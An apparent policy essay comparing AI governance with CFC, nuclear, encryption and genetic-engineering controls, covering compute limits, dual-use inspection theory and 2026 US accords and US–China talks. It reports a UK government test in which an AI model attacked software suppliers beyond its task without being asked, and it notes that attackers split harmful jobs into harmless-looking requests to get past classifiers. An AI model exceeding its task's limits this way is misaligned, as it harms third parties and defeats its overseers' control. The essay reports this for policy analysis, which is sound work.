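The falling cost of doing without CFCs strengthened the Montreal Protocol. *Polluted Data* (1997), by Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges, reports that in 1988 American regulators expected a 50% cut to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 they were planning to end production altogether, at an estimated $2.45 per kilogram. Each improvement in the substitutes gave countries less reason to cheat and made stricter limits easier to accept.

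But the substitute has to be cheaper for the person who might cheat, and the Chinese foam factories that went back to CFC-11 had no cheaper substitute.

For AI, the equivalent would be a safe system that did the same work as a dangerous one for less money. Safety research could help by making safe systems cheaper, but better training methods usually make both kinds cheaper. Substitutes also don't stop someone who wants the dangerous capability itself, such as a terrorist who wants a harmful virus.

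### What would make a control last?

A limit on training can keep working for a while if governments tighten it on a schedule. If f is 10, they have to lower the limit tenfold every year to keep the same capability out of reach, and they may have to change it faster than the ozone treaty's members ever changed their limits. Each cut also brings more sites under inspection.

A limit on training computation can't be tightened forever. Barnett thinks control through computing would probably become infeasible once a capability can be trained on a single chip. Training at the commonly proposed limit of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 H100 chips running for 90 days. If f is the factor by which the computation needed for a capability falls each year, one chip could do the same job in 90 days after about seven years if f is 3, four and a half if f is 6, and three if f is 16. The real waits are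 probably longer, since new methods seem to help small runs less.

He concludes that governments that want more than a few months of restraint would also have to restrict some AI research, which would lower f. In the billion-dollar example, cutting f from 16 to 3 adds almost four years, whereas cutting the small group's budget tenfold adds ten months. Restricting research would be intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible while few people can advance the frontier. This would work much less well once AI systems can do the research, and methods already discovered are almost impossible to take back.

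Even a complete pause can become harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop at the same time, with one six months ahead. Both keep adding chips, so the later a country secretly restarts, the faster it can advance. The country behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it restarted immediately, but less than six if it restarted after two years. That would leave the leader less time to notice and respond. Both countries then have to pay for increasingly close monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

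In Gan's example that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 32 months, and a verified commitment by both sides to do safety research extends it to about 26. The scenario is invented, but all three periods are far shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. A pause that also stopped countries from adding chips should last longer, because the growth in chips limits how long the agreement lasts in his model.

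Tightening and pausing therefore make sense mainly to gain time for developing protections that don't depend on the attacker's budget. For hacking, that could be software with few weaknesses left to find. For engineered viruses, it could be vaccines that companies can make within weeks. For AI systems themselves, it would be a reliable way to make them do what people intend, cheap enough that even a careless developer would use it. Smallpox shows that such protections may not be permanent, since people lost their immunity after eradication and cheap DNA synthesis has made it worth having again.

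## Can harmful uses of AI be separated from useful ones?

Software that is hard to hack and vaccines that companies can make within weeks will take years to develop. Until then, governments would like to stop the harmful uses of AI and keep the useful ones. They have tried this with other dual-use technologies, and the results have varied widely.

### What makes a dual-use technology hard to control?

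Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling AI dual-use doesn't settle whether countries can agree to limit it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for an arms agreement depend on two properties of the technology.

Two features of a technology affect how hard it is to inspect for military use. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. A battleship's heavy armour and large guns make it easy to tell from a cargo ship. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones would also see how the company builds its commercial ones, and how many armed ones it could make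 in a war. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more secrets it risks by letting inspectors in.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, with several ways to check them | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that countries check from a distance or with restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and drones since 2006: no agreements |

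The best evidence comes from technologies that changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spy satellites had improved too, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which American intelligence stressed how different the missiles and space rockets had become.

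Harmful uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate from useful ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no inspections, because American officials expected to recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it, and both soldiers and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much.

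Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and split some of them into periods, which gave them 29 cases. They count 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Their theory also predicts only "modest" prospects in two of the four boxes, which fits success and failure about equally well. They count both the failed missile talks of 1964 and the successful nuclear inspections as strong support. They count motor vehicles as strong support too, although probably few governments ever wanted a treaty to limit them.

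They expect military AI to be hard to tell apart from civilian AI, because the difference would be hidden in the code. Countries would refuse to show that code to a rival because so much else depends on similar systems. They suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of which systems they have, but admit that this means responding only after the damage is done.

Their sample gives limited guidance on AI, however. It leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, and AI is arguably closer to those. Vaynman and Volpe note that no international agreement limits the technologies they left out, but also that countries would have gained little from limiting them. If advanced AI could kill everyone, countries would gain a great deal from limiting it, and none of the 29 cases shows what they would do then.

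How easy it is to tell harmful uses from useful ones also depends partly on choices governments make. The way the superpowers built and deployed their missiles made them easier to recognise. Governments could similarly require developers to train models on dangerous biological data only at separate, registered sites, which would make violations easier to spot.

### Where the earlier projects drew the line

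The smallpox campaign hardly had to separate harmful uses of the virus from useful ones. Nobody made a living from the virus, and the vaccine came from a related one, so eradication took away nothing that people wanted. The only people who wanted to keep the virus were researchers who used the laboratory stocks for work on drugs and vaccines.

CFCs damaged the ozone layer in the same way whether they escaped from hairspray or medical equipment. Members of the Montreal Protocol therefore only had to decide which uses they could do without. In 1992 they agreed to exempt a use if it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical to society. Asthma inhalers qualified for years, and members approved a fixed quantity of CFCs for them until manufacturers had switched to other propellants.

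The nuclear case was harder, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear energy and the same plutonium can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Governments based the distinction on materials and facilities, which inspectors could measure and visit. Vaynman and Volpe think countries accepted this because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from everything else. Even West German officials, who feared for their nuclear trade secrets, raised no concern in 1967 about secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also saw inspection as a way to show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

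### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to sell India the heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist yet, and neither agreement gave inspectors access to the reactor. CIRUS started up in 1960. A few years later India opened a plant nearby that extracted plutonium from used fuel. India planned to run future power stations on plutonium, so building the plant was a normal step, but it also brought the country closer to a bomb.

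Peaceful nuclear explosions were once a respectable idea. American engineers tested them for digging craters and releasing natural gas, and the Soviet Union ran an even larger programme. But a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore required countries without nuclear weapons to give up all "other nuclear explosive devices" too, and India refused to join.

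India's suppliers anticipated the problem. In 1970 the United States told India that it would regard any nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, as a breach of their contract if it used plutonium made with American heavy water. Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau sent Indira Gandhi a similar warning in 1971. Gandhi's government did not accept that its promises ruled out a peaceful explosion.

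On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, about 100 metres under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, said it was exploring uses such as mining and earth-moving, and denied any intention of building weapons. It had broken no treaty, and by its own reading it had kept its promises to Canada and the United States. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States responded more mildly and went on supplying fuel for an Indian power station. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists who had led the work, said publicly that the device had been a bomb. India tested more devices the following year and declared itself a nuclear power.

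The promises failed because they depended on what India said the device was for. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to the test, instead attached conditions to the equipment and material. The case also shows that sharing a technology for good uses can spread harmful ones. Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, although it also produced much of today's system for preventing it.

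*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a similar proposal for AI, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out. India's case is a warning about such sharing, but a company that provides a model over the internet can cut off a customer the same day, whereas Canada could not take back its reactor. The company loses that control if it hands over chips or model weights.

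### One model, many uses

A single AI model can write software, search it for security flaws and answer questions about biology. These abilities are hard to separate because they draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that can repair a program can usually also find ways to break it, and people who develop vaccines need to know how viruses infect cells.

It is often hard to tell from a request whether the use is harmful. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same thing in the same words. An attacker can also split a job into small tasks that look harmless one at a time.

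Developers try to separate harmful uses from useful ones with classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. Suppose people send a model a million requests about computer security in a day, and one in a thousand comes from an attacker. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 950 harmful requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Roughly 95% of the blocked requests would be legitimate, and 50 harmful ones would still get through. Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off between missing a loss of nuclear material and raising a false alarm, but they usually have far fewer cases to judge.

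A developer can also restrict who uses a model instead of what they use it for. OpenAI did some of both when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for more users through a programme called Daybreak. Governments license explosives in a similar way, with sellers checking who buyers are because they can't tell from the product how it will be used.

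One test suggests that checking users is not enough, because a model can cause harm on its own during a legitimate job. The British government's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked software suppliers outside the limits of its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. The testers had switched off the hacking classifiers, so the results don't show how well the released version's restrictions work.

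Restrictions like these also work only while the weights stay private. Open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by several months, so a developer who withholds an ability mostly gains time.

### Which kinds of AI resemble uranium?

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies that governments or scientists have tried to govern since the Second World War, and asks which of them each kind of AI resembles.

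| Precedent | What people tried to control | What happened | The kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Materials, tests and delivery systems | Far fewer nuclear powers than people feared | Dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists' own experiments | Worked in the 1970s, failed in 2018 | Dangerous but easy to get |
| The internet | Little, since engineers wrote the standards | Rapid growth, with security problems later | Low-risk |
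| Encryption | Exports of software | The United States largely gave up around 2000 | None (he treats it as a warning) |

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the 1970s only governments had much use for it, but then academics published a powerful new method and businesses began to need it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried and failed to get the government to stop funding the research. In 1979 it began consulting academics instead, and they agreed to let it review some research before publication.

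That agreement broke down as the internet grew. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export at a time when banks and online shops were coming to rely on it. Determined foreign users got it anyway, while American software companies lost sales. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years. Some products had included encryption deliberately weakened to satisfy the rules, and it was still causing security flaws decades later.

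Vermeer concludes from this that controls are weak when they depend on stopping the spread of software or model weights, and that they lose support when they set national security against the economy. The second lesson may matter more for AI because so much of the economy now uses it.

Genetic engineering went better at first. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and they voluntarily stopped some of the experiments because they worried that they might create something dangerous. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Scientists everywhere respected the pause. Vermeer attributes its success to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions about safety. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth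 of babies whose genes he had edited, despite official rules and warnings from other scientists. A court later sent him to prison for three years.

Asilomar is probably a better model for governing careful researchers than for stopping terrorists. Vermeer sets biological weapons aside and treats genetic engineering as a technology without a military use, so the case shows little about people who want to do harm. He also doubts that scientists could repeat Asilomar with AI. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and many of those who signed it carried on anyway.

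Another difficulty with his scheme is that one general model can belong in several rows of the table. Its ability to help with spelling is low-risk, while its ability to help with hacking may be dangerous and, for now, expensive to build. A government can't apply internet rules to one part of a model and nuclear rules to another. It has to apply the strictest rules that any of the model's abilities requires, or rely on the developer to block access to that ability.

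### Limiting training instead of use

A limit on the size of training runs avoids the question of what a model is for. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar when it banned every kind of nuclear explosive instead of trying to tell peaceful ones from weapons. To enforce the training limit, an official would need to know only how much computing a developer had used, and a minister could easily understand the rule.

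In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this could move AI from the bottom right box to the top right one, where countries have reached agreements. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but from outside, one used to train a new model can look much the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Falling costs will make the training runs that matter even harder to identify.

Scale is a crude measure of danger, too. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, but he set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. His officials evidently thought that a small model could be dangerous if it specialised in the wrong subject, and a rule that allows for this has to ask about use again. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

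The greater drawback is that a strict limit on training stops useful models along with harmful ones. That might be hard to justify for someone who mainly fears terrorists and hackers, but not for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable system is dangerous whatever its owner wants from it. In his view, separating harmful uses of such a system from useful ones would not remove the danger, while a limit on training at least addresses the system itself.

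### Who would have to give something up?

DuPont could afford to stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. For OpenAI and Anthropic, general-purpose AI is almost the whole business. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and in late September Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources. If developers could remove the harmful abilities and sell the rest, regulation would cost them little. The harder it is to separate harmful abilities from useful ones, the more of this income a strict rule would threaten.

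The American and Chinese governments both expect AI to make them richer and their armies stronger, and each fears that the other will get ahead. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that people must manage carefully, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). He also said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain it, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. His position assumes that the bad elements can be managed separately from the good, and that each country can do this on its own.

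#### The White House accord

The main American attempt to manage harmful uses of AI is an accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

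Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By then they are also to announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models in critical areas. Those areas include cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the longer extract in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

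An outside auditor is a delegated check, but a weak one if the company picks the auditor and writes the standards. None of the reported commitments limits what a company may train or which abilities it may sell. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they at least address the kind of behaviour the British testers saw in Astra.

At the December meeting, officials also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography protects both bank payments and military messages, so even mathematical research can be dual-use.

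#### The US–China dialogue

In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November.

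On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods may be difficult. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a 2024 study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a good test for dangerous hacking ability may similarly reveal what the tester knows about hacking.

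After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese news agency's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

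Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of rule, which covers what countries do with AI rather than the systems themselves. But it would be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. The leaders did not settle their dispute over AI chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times expects them to meet again in Miami in December.

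#### Calls to slow down

Pacing development would require more of the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between governments. According to Sputnik, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. Trump replied that the United States could not let China take the lead.

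Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to bring in the evaluators, which a company can do without its rivals' cooperation. The December commitments don't address the speed of AI development. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others, and companies that slowed down together would still need some assurance about their Chinese competitors. Only governments could give them that assurance, and Trump has ruled out the kind of global rules that might provide it.
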